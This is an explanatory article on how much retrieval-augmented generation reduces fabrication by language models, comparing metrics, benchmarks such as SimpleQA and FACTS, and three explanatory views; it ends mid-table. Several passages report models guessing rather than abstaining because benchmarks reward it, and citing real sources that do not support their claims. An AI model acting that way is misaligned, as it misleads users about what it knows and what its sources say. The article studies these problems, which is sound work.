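# How Much Retrieval-Augmented Generation Reduces Fabrication by Language Models

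## How retrieval works and how fabrication is counted

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program finds passages relevant to the user's question, in a private document collection or on the open web, and adds them to a language model's input before the model answers. Lewis, Perez and colleagues introduced the term in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) for a system that searched Wikipedia. Web search inside a chatbot is also a form of RAG.

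Developers use retrieval to give models access to recent news and private files, and to try to reduce fabrication, meaning false or unsupported statements that a model presents as fact. Researchers usually call this hallucination in benchmarks, the standard question sets on which they score models. How much retrieval reduces fabrication depends on the model, the questions, the documents and, more than one might expect, how testers count fabrications.

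### Why a model fabricates without documents

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a very large body of text. It stores what it retains in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and a closed-book model (one without documents or search) has nothing else to draw on. Spelling mistakes vanish as models improve because spelling follows rules. No rule predicts a private person's birthday, so unless the training text contained it often enough for the model to retain it, the model produces a plausible date based only on the general form of birthdays.

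In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) turned this intuition into a theorem. They proved that a newly trained model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice its error rate at the apparently easier task of sorting true statements from false ones. For arbitrary facts, sorting is close to guesswork. For example, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The bound assumes a calibrated model, one whose probabilities match the frequencies in its training text, and a model can escape it by declining to answer. Later training could teach models to do this, but most benchmarks give no credit for it and so reward guessing. When the researchers asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, which is in autumn, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave 3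 July, 15 June and 1 January in three attempts.

### One question, step by step

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short questions with a single answer each. For example, the reference answer to "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" is Michio Sugeno.

Before a retrieval system takes any questions, it splits its documents into passages and stores them in an index. Lewis and colleagues split a 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. Where the text is split affects whether a passage can answer a question. If an award's name ends one passage and the list of winners begins the next, neither passage alone shows who won the award.

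When the question arrives, the system turns it into a query, either by using the user's words unchanged or by having a model rewrite them, here perhaps as "Frank Rosenblatt Award recipients 2010". A retriever then compares the query with the index. Sparse retrieval looks for shared words, while dense retrieval converts the query and every passage into embeddings, long lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning near one another. In Lewis and colleagues' system, the score of a passage z for a query x depended on the inner product of their embeddings, d(z)·q(x), which is calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results.

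Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, that word matching and embedding search fail in different cases, so many systems run both and merge the rankings. Word matching cannot find a paraphrase but is the safer choice for proper names. "Rosenblatt" is a rare word, so word matching should do well here, while an embedding search might return passages about Rosenblatt himself or about the award in another year.

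This first pass retrieves many candidate passages. A reranker, often a slower model that reads the question together with each candidate, then reorders them by relevance, and the system keeps the top few. Keeping more may not help, because models make poor use of passages in the middle of a long input.

The system then adds the surviving passages to the prompt next to the question. The model's parameters do not change, and it generates the answer word by word as it would without the passages, except that its input may now include the name "Michio Sugeno". Researchers call the context sufficient when the passages contain enough information to answer the question, but the model may still not use that information.

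The citation comes last, and it can fail in two ways. In a reference failure, the cited source does not exist or the answer misidentifies it. In a content-grounding failure, the source is real but does not support the claim. Even a sound citation does not prove that the answer came from the source. As Tang and colleagues point out, the model may have found a source for an answer it already had.

Early RAG systems ran this sequence once per question. Suppose the question is where the winner of the 2010 Rosenblatt Award studied. The question doesn't name the winner, Sugeno, and a page about Sugeno's education may not mention the award, so a single search will probably fail. A system that can search again can find the name in the first passages and search for it next. *T-Search* (2026) describes benchmarks whose questions never name the thing the searcher has to find.

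In a fixed pipeline the designer decides when to search, but in what Tang and colleagues call agentic RAG, the model decides whether to search, what to look for and when to stop. Repeated searches take longer. One system in their survey needed 0.35 seconds for a question it answered directly, 3.08 seconds with one retrieval and 27.18 seconds with several. Because the model may choose not to search, a test run "with search" often measures the effect of allowing search, and some of the answers come from memory.

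### True and supported are different things

An answer is factual if it agrees with the world and faithful if it agrees with the text supplied to the model. Suppose the retrieved page contains a misprint that credits the 2010 award to the winner from another year. A model that repeats the misprint gives a faithful answer that is factually wrong. It could instead ignore the page and correctly answer "Michio Sugeno" from memory, which would be factual but unfaithful.

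A faithfulness test counts a true statement as an error if the reference text does not contain it, but a factuality test does not, so the two kinds of score are not interchangeable. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) gives the example of a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. The addition may well be true, but it is not in the reference text. The problem is an old one in research on automatic summaries. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) reported that, among the systems of that time, those pretrained on general text had the highest share of added material that was true. That makes sense, since a model that has learned more facts has more true things to add.

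### Four measures and a worked example

A model's responses to N questions consist of C correct answers, W wrong answers and A abstentions, so N = C + W + A. Three error rates use these counts, and a fourth applies to long answers.

The error rate over all questions is W/N. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) uses it under the name "hallucination rate".

The error rate over attempted questions is W/(C + W), which excludes abstentions. It equals one minus what Wei and colleagues call "correct given attempted".

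The guessing rate, W/(W + A), is the share of questions on which a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, out of those it did not get right. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) call this the hallucination rate in *AA-Omniscience*, a 6,000-question benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and add partly correct answers to the denominator. At the benchmark's launch, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting answered 39% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%. That rate applies only to the other 61% of questions, so the model was wrong on about 49% of the whole set.

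For long answers, which may contain dozens of statements, evaluators count claims. The unsupported-claim rate is U/K, where K is the number of claims checked and U is the number that fail. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes one procedure in which a model lists the factual claims in an answer, and then a model with web access checks them in batches of ten and marks each one true, false or unsure. This tests factuality, while checking the same claims against the retrieved passages would test faithfulness.

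Some evaluators instead count answers with at least one error, which can give quite a different result. On prompts representative of ChatGPT use, OpenAI found that gpt-5-thinking had a 65% lower share of claims with an error than its predecessor o3, and a 78% lower share of answers with at least one major error.

Those percentages are relative reductions. If a rate falls from r₀ to r₁, the absolute reduction is r₀ − r₁, in percentage points, and the relative reduction is (r₀ − r₁)/r₀. A fall from 4% to 2% and a fall from 80% to 40% are both relative reductions of 50%, but the first means 2 fewer errors in a hundred and the second means 40 fewer.

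OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper by Kalai and colleagues, compares two models on SimpleQA without web access. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of questions, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. The older o4-mini abstained on 1%, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong.

| Measure | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
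|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate over all questions, W/N | 75.0% | 26.0% | 49.0 points | 65.3% |
| Error rate over attempted questions, W/(C + W) | 75.8% | 54.2% | 21.6 points | 28.5% |
| Guessing rate, W/(W + A) | 98.7% | 33.3% | 65.4 points | 66.2% |

The unsupported-claim rate doesn't need a separate row in the table. It equals the error rate over attempted questions if each short answer makes one claim, an abstention makes none, and the checker tests each claim against the reference answer.

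The same answers can correctly be described as showing a drop in hallucinations of two-thirds or of a bit over a quarter, depending on whether the rate covers all questions or only those the model answered. The newer model gives 26 wrong answers per hundred questions, compared with 75 for o4-mini, which is a real gain. But more than half of the answers it does give are still wrong. It also answered slightly fewer questions correctly, so a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy alone would put o4-mini ahead.

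If o4-mini had declined questions at random until it attempted 48 in a hundred, as many as its successor did, its wrong answers would have dropped from 75 to about 36. That is roughly four-fifths of the 49-point improvement, with no gain in judgment. Its correct answers would also have dropped, from 24 to about 12, whereas the successor got 22 right. The successor either declined selectively or had other facts to draw on, and the totals don't show which. Declining at random doesn't affect the expected error rate over attempted questions, so that rate shows a smaller gain.

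Retrieval can improve some measures of fabrication while worsening another. Suppose that, without documents, a model gets 40 of 100 questions right and 30 wrong, and declines 30. With search, it gets 80 right and 12 wrong, and declines 8. Its error rate falls from 30% to 12% over all questions, and from 43% to 13% over attempted questions. Its guessing rate, which on its own would suggest that retrieval had made the model worse, rises from 50% to 60% because the model now answers most of the questions it used to decline.

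### Same model, same questions

In OpenAI's example, the error rate over all questions was 49 points lower for gpt-5-thinking-mini than for o4-mini, even though neither model could search the web. If someone had compared o4-mini without search to gpt-5-thinking-mini with search, that whole drop would have looked like an effect of retrieval. Comparing two legal research products, or last year's chatbot with this year's, has the same problem because the model, the instructions and often the questions change along with the search.

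A paired comparison runs the same model on the same questions with and without retrieval, so differences between models or questions don't affect the result. The instructions have to match as well. Jackson and colleagues tell every model to answer only if it is confident, and a test that did this in only one condition would also measure the effect of that instruction. Comparing the answers question by question also shows where retrieval does harm. If retrieval corrects 20 wrong answers but makes 5 right answers wrong, the totals show only a net gain of 15.

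There is a statistical benefit besides. Write S for a question's score with search and B for its score without. The uncertainty of the average difference depends on

Var(S − B) = Var(S) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(S, B).

Questions that are hard without search tend to stay somewhat hard with it, so the covariance between the two sets of scores is usually positive, and pairing them by question reduces the variance of the difference. In a worked example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), pairing cuts that variance by a third without requiring more data.

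An early study of this kind, *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), tested ten models without retrieval and with Wikipedia text found by two retrievers. As a control, it also had the models write their own background documents before answering. This lengthens the prompt without adding outside knowledge, which helps separate the effect of the retrieved facts from the effect of extra text. Retrieval significantly improved the smaller models. Researchers have since added other conditions, such as giving the model the correct evidence directly, or removing or contradicting the evidence to see whether the answer changes.

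These additions matter because a model with search can answer correctly without using what it retrieved. Lewis and colleagues found that their system still got 11.8% right on questions where none of the retrieved passages contained the answer. Tang and colleagues credit retrieval with a correct answer to a particular question only if the model could not have answered without the evidence and the evidence changed its answer. A paired comparison measures only the average effect of turning retrieval on, but that is usually what a buyer or user wants to know.

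### When the judge is a model

These tests are usually graded by an automated judge, a second language model that decides whether an answer is correct or a claim is supported. Short answers are easier to judge than long ones. Wei and colleagues checked 300 graded SimpleQA answers and disagreed with the judge on two, although they estimate that about 3% of the benchmark's questions have problems such as ambiguous wording. For long answers, OpenAI reported 75% agreement between its judge and human reviewers on whether individual claims were factual, and concluded from the disagreements that the judge tended to catch more errors than the humans did.

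A judge's mistakes bias the score in a predictable way. Let θ be the true share of correct answers, q₁ the chance that the judge passes a correct answer, and q₀ the chance that it fails a wrong one. The expected reported share is then

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) illustrates the bias with a judge that fails 10% of correct answers and passes 30% of wrong ones. Suppose retrieval halves a model's true error rate, from 40% to 20%. This judge would report a fall from 34% to 22%, so a 50% relative reduction would appear as 35%. Researchers can correct the bias by measuring q₁ and q₀ on a sample graded by humans and solving the equation for θ.

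Automated judges can also be too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, the judge agreed with human raters on 88.3% of answers. It failed another 10.8% that the humans accepted and passed the remaining 0.9%, which they rejected. The humans put the error rate at 28%, while the judge put it at almost 38%. The judge often marked down answers that were accurate but underspecified.

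The correction works only if the judge errs equally often with and without retrieval, and there is reason to doubt this. Answers with retrieval may be longer and include citations, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists knowledge bias and sensitivity to prompt wording among judges' known faults. A judge that relies on its own knowledge may pass a true statement that the cited page does not contain, even though a faithfulness test is meant to catch such statements. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore asks evaluators to justify any correction that assumes the same judge errors for every system being compared. If two systems score nearly the same, even a modest remaining bias can make the worse one look better.

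## Three views of what retrieval does to fabrication

A paired comparison measures how much retrieval changes a model's error rate but doesn't explain the change. Researchers and companies offer three explanations, and they disagree about how much fabrication will remain once search works well. The missing-knowledge view is that a model fabricates mostly because it lacks a fact or has an outdated one, so supplying the fact removes most of the problem. The changed-error view is that retrieval mainly replaces invented sources with real ones that don't support the claims attached to them. The guessing view is that models fabricate because training and testing reward guessing over saying "I don't know", so retrieval helps only where it finds the answer.

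### The missing-knowledge view

When Lewis and colleagues introduced RAG, they complained that developers could not easily expand or revise what a language model had memorized. Their system paired an index of Wikipedia with BART, a language model with 400 million parameters. On Natural Questions, a set of general-knowledge questions, the system's answers matched the reference exactly 44.5% of the time. The best closed-book model in the comparison, which had 11 billion parameters but no text to consult, reached 36.6%.

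The researchers also asked people to compare 452 pairs of *Jeopardy!*-style clues, one written by BART alone and one by the RAG system. The evaluators found the RAG clue more factual in 42.7% of pairs and the BART clue more factual in 7.1%. In the remaining half, the clues were equally good or equally poor, or the evaluators did not agree.

Lewis and colleagues tested stale knowledge more directly. They listed 82 political offices that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, and built a separate index from Wikipedia as it stood on each date. With the 2016 index, the system named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly, and with the 2018 index it named 68% of the 2018 leaders. When the dates did not match, accuracy dropped to 12% for the 2016 leaders and 4% for the 2018 leaders. Nobody retrained the model between runs, so only the change of documents can explain the different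 answers. This is good evidence that retrieval can correct stale knowledge if someone keeps the index current. Lewis and colleagues also warned that no outside source is likely to be entirely factual.

In *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021) tried retrieval-augmented generation on chatbots, which have to work out from a whole conversation what to look up. They trained BART with and without retrieval on conversations in which one of the two speakers could consult Wikipedia. They tested the chatbots on 58 topics that the training conversations had not covered. Raters read 100 responses from each system and judged whether each response contained any factual errors and whether it contained any correct knowledge.

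| System | Passages retrieved | Some content false | Some correct knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART alone | None | 68.2% | 34.1% |
| FiD-RAG | 5 | 7.9% | 96.1% |
| FiD-RAG | 25 | 19.8% | 81.4% |
| RAG-Token | 5 | 17.0% | 93.2% |
| RAG-Token | 25 | 21.5% | 88.7% |

FiD-RAG encodes each passage separately and then draws on all of them together as it writes, while RAG-Token averages the next-word predictions it gets from each passage. Across all the systems in the study, retrieval reduced the rate of responses with false content by 68% to 88% in relative terms. Increasing the number of passages from 5 to 25 raised that rate for both systems in the table.

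The study had two weaknesses. The raters were researchers from the same laboratory, and they could probably tell which systems used retrieval because they saw the retrieved passage beside each response. The sample was also small, at 100 responses per system, which gives the 68.2% figure a margin of error of about nine points. The effect is probably too large for these problems to explain, but it was measured on a model with little factual knowledge. Asked to chat about the French footballer Thierry Henry, BART without retrieval said he was born in 1931 and had played for England's youth teams. With retrieval, it gave the correct birth year, 1977, but called him the current manager of Monaco, a job he had left after the researchers' copy of Wikipedia was made.

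One result from Shuster and colleagues supports the view that missing knowledge causes fabrication, as well as the use of retrieval to reduce it. If missing knowledge is the cause, retrieval should help most on unfamiliar topics. They measured how many words each response shared with the passage the human speaker had used. Their best retrieval systems improved this score by 70% on topics from the training conversations and by 85% on new ones.

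Today's models have memorized far more than BART had, but they still lack information about events after their training. In *SoK*, a survey of systems that let the model direct its own searches, Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026) trace fabrication on new and niche subjects to the model's knowledge being fixed at training. They attribute many of the remaining errors in older RAG systems to searching only once, which prevents the model from retrieving evidence it later turns out to need. They propose letting the model search again when the first results fall short, but warn that an early mistake can carry over into later steps.

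Companies that sell search make the same case to developers. Google tells users of its Gemini models that connecting them to Google Search will "reduce model hallucinations by basing responses on real-world information." Elsewhere in its documentation, Google writes that a model with search can "answer questions that it couldn't have answered accurately otherwise", which is the missing-knowledge view. When Google launched the feature for developers in 2024, it listed "Reduced hallucinations" as the first reason to use it.

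Legal publishers have promised more. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford-led study of legal research tools, quotes a Thomson Reuters executive who said RAG "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero" in one of the company's products. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

The best recent evidence for this view comes from short factual questions. GPT-5-thinking with web search answers 95.1% of SimpleQA correctly, which leaves little room for improvement because about 3% of the benchmark's questions are faulty. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), which is critical of this view, cites the 95.1% score as a reason to build a harder test.

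### The changed-error view

Fan and colleagues ask models for long answers with citations, over several turns of conversation, about law, medicine and academic research. They also test coding, which has its own error categories. They reject what they call the "common belief" that web search can resolve hallucinations. In one of their examples, a model describing SimpleQA cited the right paper, with the right authors and year, but made up the claim that the benchmark covers time-sensitive knowledge. The paper says that the benchmark's reference answers should not change over time.

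Search might fix references more easily than content because, as Fan and colleagues suggest, paper titles appear all over the web, whereas a paper's details often appear only in its full text. In their tests, the models could not open PDF files from the links that search returned. A model that finds a suitable source but cannot open it still has enough information about its general subject to write a convincing sentence about it.

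Their results for GPT-5.2-thinking fit this account closely. On research questions, web search cut reference failures from 28.1% of claims to 6.4%. Subtracting these from the overall hallucination rate gives the share of claims that cite a real, correctly identified source that does not support them. That share fell only from 47% to 46%. For Claude Opus 4.5 it fell from 45% to 23%, so search does not always produce this pattern.

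Magesh and colleagues reach a similar position in law, writing that "RAG systems are no panacea". They count a response as a hallucination if it contains incorrect information or falsely asserts that a source supports a statement. By that definition, the leading legal tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4 did without retrieval. The linked citations LexisNexis had promised guarantee only that a case exists, but a lawyer also needs to know what the court held. In one of the study's examples, a Westlaw tool attributed a statement about deadlines to a nonexistent paragraph of the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure.

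They also give reasons to expect such errors to persist in law. Search programs mostly look for similar text, but two opinions can use nearly the same words even though only one applies in the user's state or is still good law. Some questions have no settled answer in any document. And where a special rule conflicts with a general one, the general rule may have appeared so often in the training data that the model relies on it instead of the retrieved passage.

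An invented case is easy to expose, because a search for its name finds nothing. Checking whether a real source supports a claim means reading the source. Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students check a little over 120 claims from ten answers about research papers, which took around ten hours, and few users will do that much work. If retrieval removes the errors that people can catch and leaves the ones they can't, people could trust wrong answers more even as the error rate falls.

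The disagreement with the missing-knowledge view is partly about definitions. Fan and colleagues count a claim as a hallucination when its citation fails, even if the claim is true. Someone who counts only false answers would record a larger benefit from the same search. Fan and colleagues expect more computation and better reading of full documents to reduce unsupported citations. They consider obscure facts a harder problem because new ones keep appearing.

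### The guessing view

Kalai et al. accept that retrieval reduces hallucination, citing Lewis et al. and Shuster et al. as evidence. Their argument is about why some fabrication remains, and it starts with the model before search is added.

The first step is their theorem that a newly trained model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice its error rate at sorting true statements from false ones. The proof uses the model as a sorter. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible false ones. The sorter accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of statements in E, and rejects it otherwise. Half the test statements are true ones drawn from V in proportion to how often they occur in the training text, and half are false ones picked at random from E.

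The sorter can go wrong in two ways, and each implies that the model produces falsehoods. If it passes a false statement, the model gives that statement a probability above 1/|E| and will sometimes generate it. If it rejects true statements, the model has given each of them very little probability. A calibrated model still spends about as much probability on rejected statements as the training text does. The true ones can absorb at most |V|/|E| of this, so the rest must fall on false ones. Adding the two cases gives

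err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ,

where err is the model's rate of false output, err_iiv is the sorter's error rate ("iiv" is short for "is it valid") and δ measures how far the model is from calibrated. For birthdays, each person has 364 wrong dates in E, against one right date and "I don't know" in V, so |V|/|E| is only about half a percent. Training keeps δ small too, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would fit the training text better. The pressure to fabricate therefore exists even if the training text contains no errors at all.

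A finished product can still avoid fabrication. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a fixed list of questions and answers, a calculator and the reply "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. Developers could train models to decline in the same way during the training that follows the initial stage.

The second step explains why they have not fully done so. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model's best answer has a probability p of being right, giving it earns p points on average and abstaining earns zero, so even a very unlikely guess raises the expected score. The researchers examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its grading scale might still rank an abstention below an answer with fabricated details. Since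 developers choose between versions of a model partly by these scores, they tend to end up with versions that guess.

The scoring argument does not depend on where the model's confidence comes from, so it applies equally to a model with retrieval. If search finds the answer, p rises to nearly one and the model no longer has to guess. If search finds nothing useful, p stays low, but the model still scores best by answering. In their words, binary grading "still rewards guessing whenever search fails to yield a confident answer". Search may also do nothing for errors that have other causes. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. A web page would not have helped, because the question already contained the information needed to answer it.

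In their post for OpenAI, Kalai and colleagues argue that better search will not close the gap completely either. They grant that some models score close to 100% on SimpleQA and so nearly eliminate hallucinations there. But people also ask about information that nobody has published, or ask questions too ambiguous to answer without clarification.

Their remedy is to put a price on errors and tell the model what it is. Suppose the instructions say that a correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns zero and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is

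p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer costs three points, and the model should answer only if it is more than 75% confident. The researchers want established benchmarks to adopt such rules, because a separate hallucination test has little influence when every other leaderboard rewards guessing.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested this on SimpleQA with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. As a simple safeguard, each model answered twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer seeking a high leaderboard rank would have dropped it. When the instructions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty.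 Without it, all four models scored below zero when the penalty for a wrong answer was three or nine points. They would have scored higher by declining every question, so telling a model the penalty evidently does not by itself make it cautious enough.

The weak point is the link between scoring and behavior. The mathematics shows that guessing raises benchmark scores, but not that models guess because of those scores. In the experiment, the researchers changed how they scored finished models but did not retrain any. OpenAI concedes in its post that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Its example also shows that developers can resist the incentive, since gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer about half of the SimpleQA questions even though most leaderboards then gave no credit for declining.

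Still, some researchers who start from a different view have found this explanation persuasive. In a separate test with short questions, Fan and colleagues found that models often declined to answer about artworks and papers that did not exist, but gave wrong answers about obscure real ones. Citing Kalai and colleagues, they suggest that models guess about real items because a faint memory of the item gives them some chance of being right.

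### Where the views part

A simple formula helps to locate the disagreement. Let s be the share of questions on which search finds sufficient context, u the error rate on those questions, and v the error rate on the rest. The error rate over all questions is then

W/N = s·u + (1 − s)·v.

On the missing-knowledge view, s is high or soon will be, and u is small. On the changed-error view, u stays large when the answer is long and needs citations. Kalai and colleagues focus mostly on v, which stays high as long as models guess.

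The best remedy depends on whether most errors occur when search succeeds or when it fails. Suppose that search succeeds on 90% of questions, and that the model gets 2% of those wrong and 80% of the rest wrong. The overall error rate is about 10%, and four-fifths of the errors occur when search fails, so teaching the model to abstain in those cases would remove most of them. If the model instead gets 30% wrong when search succeeds, the overall rate is 35%, and more than three-quarters of the errors occur even though the model has the right text. Abstaining when search fails would then remove less than a quarter of them, and the model would need to get better at using the text it retrieves.

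The first thing to measure is therefore how much retrieval reduces fabrication in short answers and in long ones. A single good passage can supply the one fact a short answer needs, but a long answer may make dozens of claims that each need support. If a model gets 2% of claims wrong and its errors are independent, an answer with 30 claims has a 45% chance of containing at least one error. A large drop on short questions is compatible with all three views, but a similar drop on long, cited answers would be strong evidence against the changed-error view.

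The guessing view is the one most affected by what models do after a failed search. If they usually decline when the retrieved text lacks the answer, then either the incentive to guess is weaker than Kalai and colleagues believe or developers have overcome it. Mishra and colleagues would have the model search again, which raises s but leaves open what it should do if the last search also fails. Retrieval can also return false pages, but a model that treats a false page as true is confident in its answer, so a penalty for wrong answers gives it no incentive to decline.

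The main test of the changed-error view is how faithfully a model's answer follows the retrieved passage when the search succeeds. This requires an experiment in which the right passage is known to be in the input. Penalties for guessing may not help much here either, since a model that misreads a passage may have high confidence in its answer.

It is harder to find out whether deployed products perform as well as benchmarks suggest. Magesh and colleagues note that many popular benchmarks consist of questions that the source documents clearly answer, which keeps s high by design. Lawyers and patients also ask questions with false premises or no settled answer. Outside researchers usually can't switch off retrieval in a commercial product, so they can't run a paired comparison.

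## Short factual questions with and without search

On questions with one short answer, web search removes most wrong answers. OpenAI's models answer 9% to 55% of SimpleQA questions correctly from memory and 88% to 95% correctly with search. The share of wrong answers falls by more than 80% in each case. However, OpenAI chose the questions in a way that favors search, and the scores with and without search come from different documents, so these are not strict paired comparisons.

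### How OpenAI chose the questions

Wei and colleagues hired people to write the questions and showed them four answers to each from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4. If all four were right, the writer had to write a new question. This guaranteed that models answering without search would score badly. Anthropic's models, which weren't used to select the questions, also scored badly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and GPT-4o got 38.2%. But Claude declined to answer 35% of the questions, so it was wrong on only 36.1%, while GPT-4o almost never declined and was wrong on 60.8%.

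The writers also had to link to a page that supported the answer. A second person then answered each question independently, and the researchers kept a question only if the two answers matched and the sources came from at least two different websites. Wikipedia is a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions.

SimpleQA therefore consists of questions that models tend to get wrong and that the web can answer, which is close to an ideal case for retrieval. The benefit is probably smaller in ordinary use, where questions aren't screened to make sure that two websites contain the answer.

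### Scores on SimpleQA

In its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI reports that gpt-5-thinking without the web answered 55% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 40% incorrectly, so it declined the other 5%. Fan and colleagues report that the same model answered 95.1% correctly with web search, but they give no source for that figure. If it is right, the model got at most 4.9% of the questions wrong with search.

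The other scores with search come from OpenAI's *New tools for building agents* (2025), which announced web search for developers. GPT-4o search preview scored 90%, and the smaller GPT-4o mini search preview scored 88%. The table lists these next to the scores Wei and colleagues measured without search.

| Model | Right without search | Right with search | Wrong without search | Wrong with search (at most) | Failures corrected (at least) |
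|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6% | 88% | 90.5% | 12% | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 90% | 60.8% | 10% | 84% |
| GPT-5-thinking | 55% | 95.1% | 40% | 4.9% | 89% |

The last column gives the minimum share of failures without search (wrong answers or abstentions) that search corrected. It equals (S − B)/(1 − B), where B and S are the shares of questions the model answered correctly without and with search. The true share is higher if search also turned some right answers into failures, because these offset corrections in S − B.

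The three models perform very differently without search, but search corrects a similar share of their failures. The gain therefore depends mainly on how often the model failed without search, and was 79 percentage points for GPT-4o mini and 40 for GPT-5-thinking. Search also narrows the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from 30 points to 2. On questions like these, GPT-4o mini with search does far better than GPT-5-thinking without it.

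Part of the gain in these comparisons may come from extra training, because the search previews are separate models that OpenAI fine-tuned for search. The baseline also depends on the version of GPT-4o. The GPT-5 system card lists GPT-4o at 44% right and 52% wrong, which would make the reduction in wrong answers at least 81% instead of 84%. But the six-point difference between the two versions of GPT-4o is small next to a gain of around 50 points, and these details seem unlikely to account for most of the effect.

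A more serious gap is that the scores with search measure only accuracy and don't separate wrong answers from abstentions. The reductions in wrong answers therefore assume the worst case, in which the model with search never declines to answer.

### Why 95% is close to the ceiling

Some of SimpleQA's questions have faulty reference answers. To check for this, Wei and colleagues gave 1,000 finished questions to a third person. The automated judge marked 56 of the answers wrong, and the researchers reviewed each one. The judge was wrong in 15 cases, the person had answered incompletely in 7, and the answer contradicted the person's own source in 6. The other 28 revealed real problems with the questions. For example, reputable websites disagree about when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve, and John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared at the same exhibition in two different years.

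If 3% of the benchmark's questions are faulty, that is around 130 questions. A model that scores 95.1% misses about 212. If those include all the faulty ones, the model has made about 80 real errors, just under 2% of the benchmark. This figure is rough because the 3% comes from a sample of 1,000, so the true share could easily be 2% or 4%, and because a model may also match a faulty reference answer by finding the same page as the question's author.

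SimpleQA therefore can't rank search-enabled models that score in the mid-nineties, because they make too few errors and too many of those errors come from faulty questions. Faulty questions also make the relative benefit of search look smaller than it is. If they account for three points of GPT-5-thinking's errors both with and without search, then search reduces its real error rate from 37% to about 2%, a reduction of 95% instead of 88%.

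The problems may be more common than the 3% estimate suggests. For *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut the benchmark to 1,000 questions after removing duplicates and checking the answers against more sources. The original contained 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. The researchers discarded 145 of the 1,218 questions left at one stage, or 12%, because the question was ambiguous or the sources conflicted. That is not a fair estimate for the whole of SimpleQA, because they had earlier favored questions that three leading models all got wrong, and models are especially likely to be marked wrong on a question with a bad reference answer.

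They also loosened the grading of numbers. The reference answer for how many UN Volunteers served in 2019 is 8,282. An answer of 8,333 was wrong under the old rules, but the new rules accept anything from 8,199 to 8,365. A user would probably not call 8,333 a fabrication.

The researchers also removed about 800 questions because the publishers of the reference pages restrict how AI companies use their sites. This may have made the remaining questions easier to answer with search. As they point out, only a few websites may have the answer to a niche question, so a search tool that respects such restrictions could miss it.

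Without tools, GPT-5 answered 50.9% of SimpleQA Verified correctly and 43.7% incorrectly. Claude Opus 4 answered 19.2% correctly and 16.3% incorrectly, and declined nearly two-thirds of the questions. Haas and colleagues write that tools produce "near perfect performance", without giving figures, and recommend the benchmark only for testing memory. With near-perfect performance, GPT-5 would give more than 40 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions. Claude Opus 4 would give about 16 fewer, and most of its improvement would come from answering questions it had declined.

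### FACTS Parametric and FACTS Search

Harder questions make it easier to see what search can't fix. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) presents a group of factuality tests from Google. One of them, FACTS Parametric, has 2,104 questions that models answer from memory. Another, FACTS Search, has 1,884 questions that every model answers using the same search engine, Brave. The wrong answers in the table are those left after subtracting correct answers and abstentions, so they may include a few that the judge could not classify.

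| Model | Parametric: right | Parametric: declined | Parametric: wrong | Search: right | Search: declined | Search: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 1.4% | 22.2% | 83.8% | 4.4% | 11.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 13.3% | 30.9% | 77.7% | 9.1% | 13.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6% | 14.0% | 55.4% | 73.2% | 16.9% | 9.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.6% | 16.4% | 67.9% | 22.5% | 9.6% |
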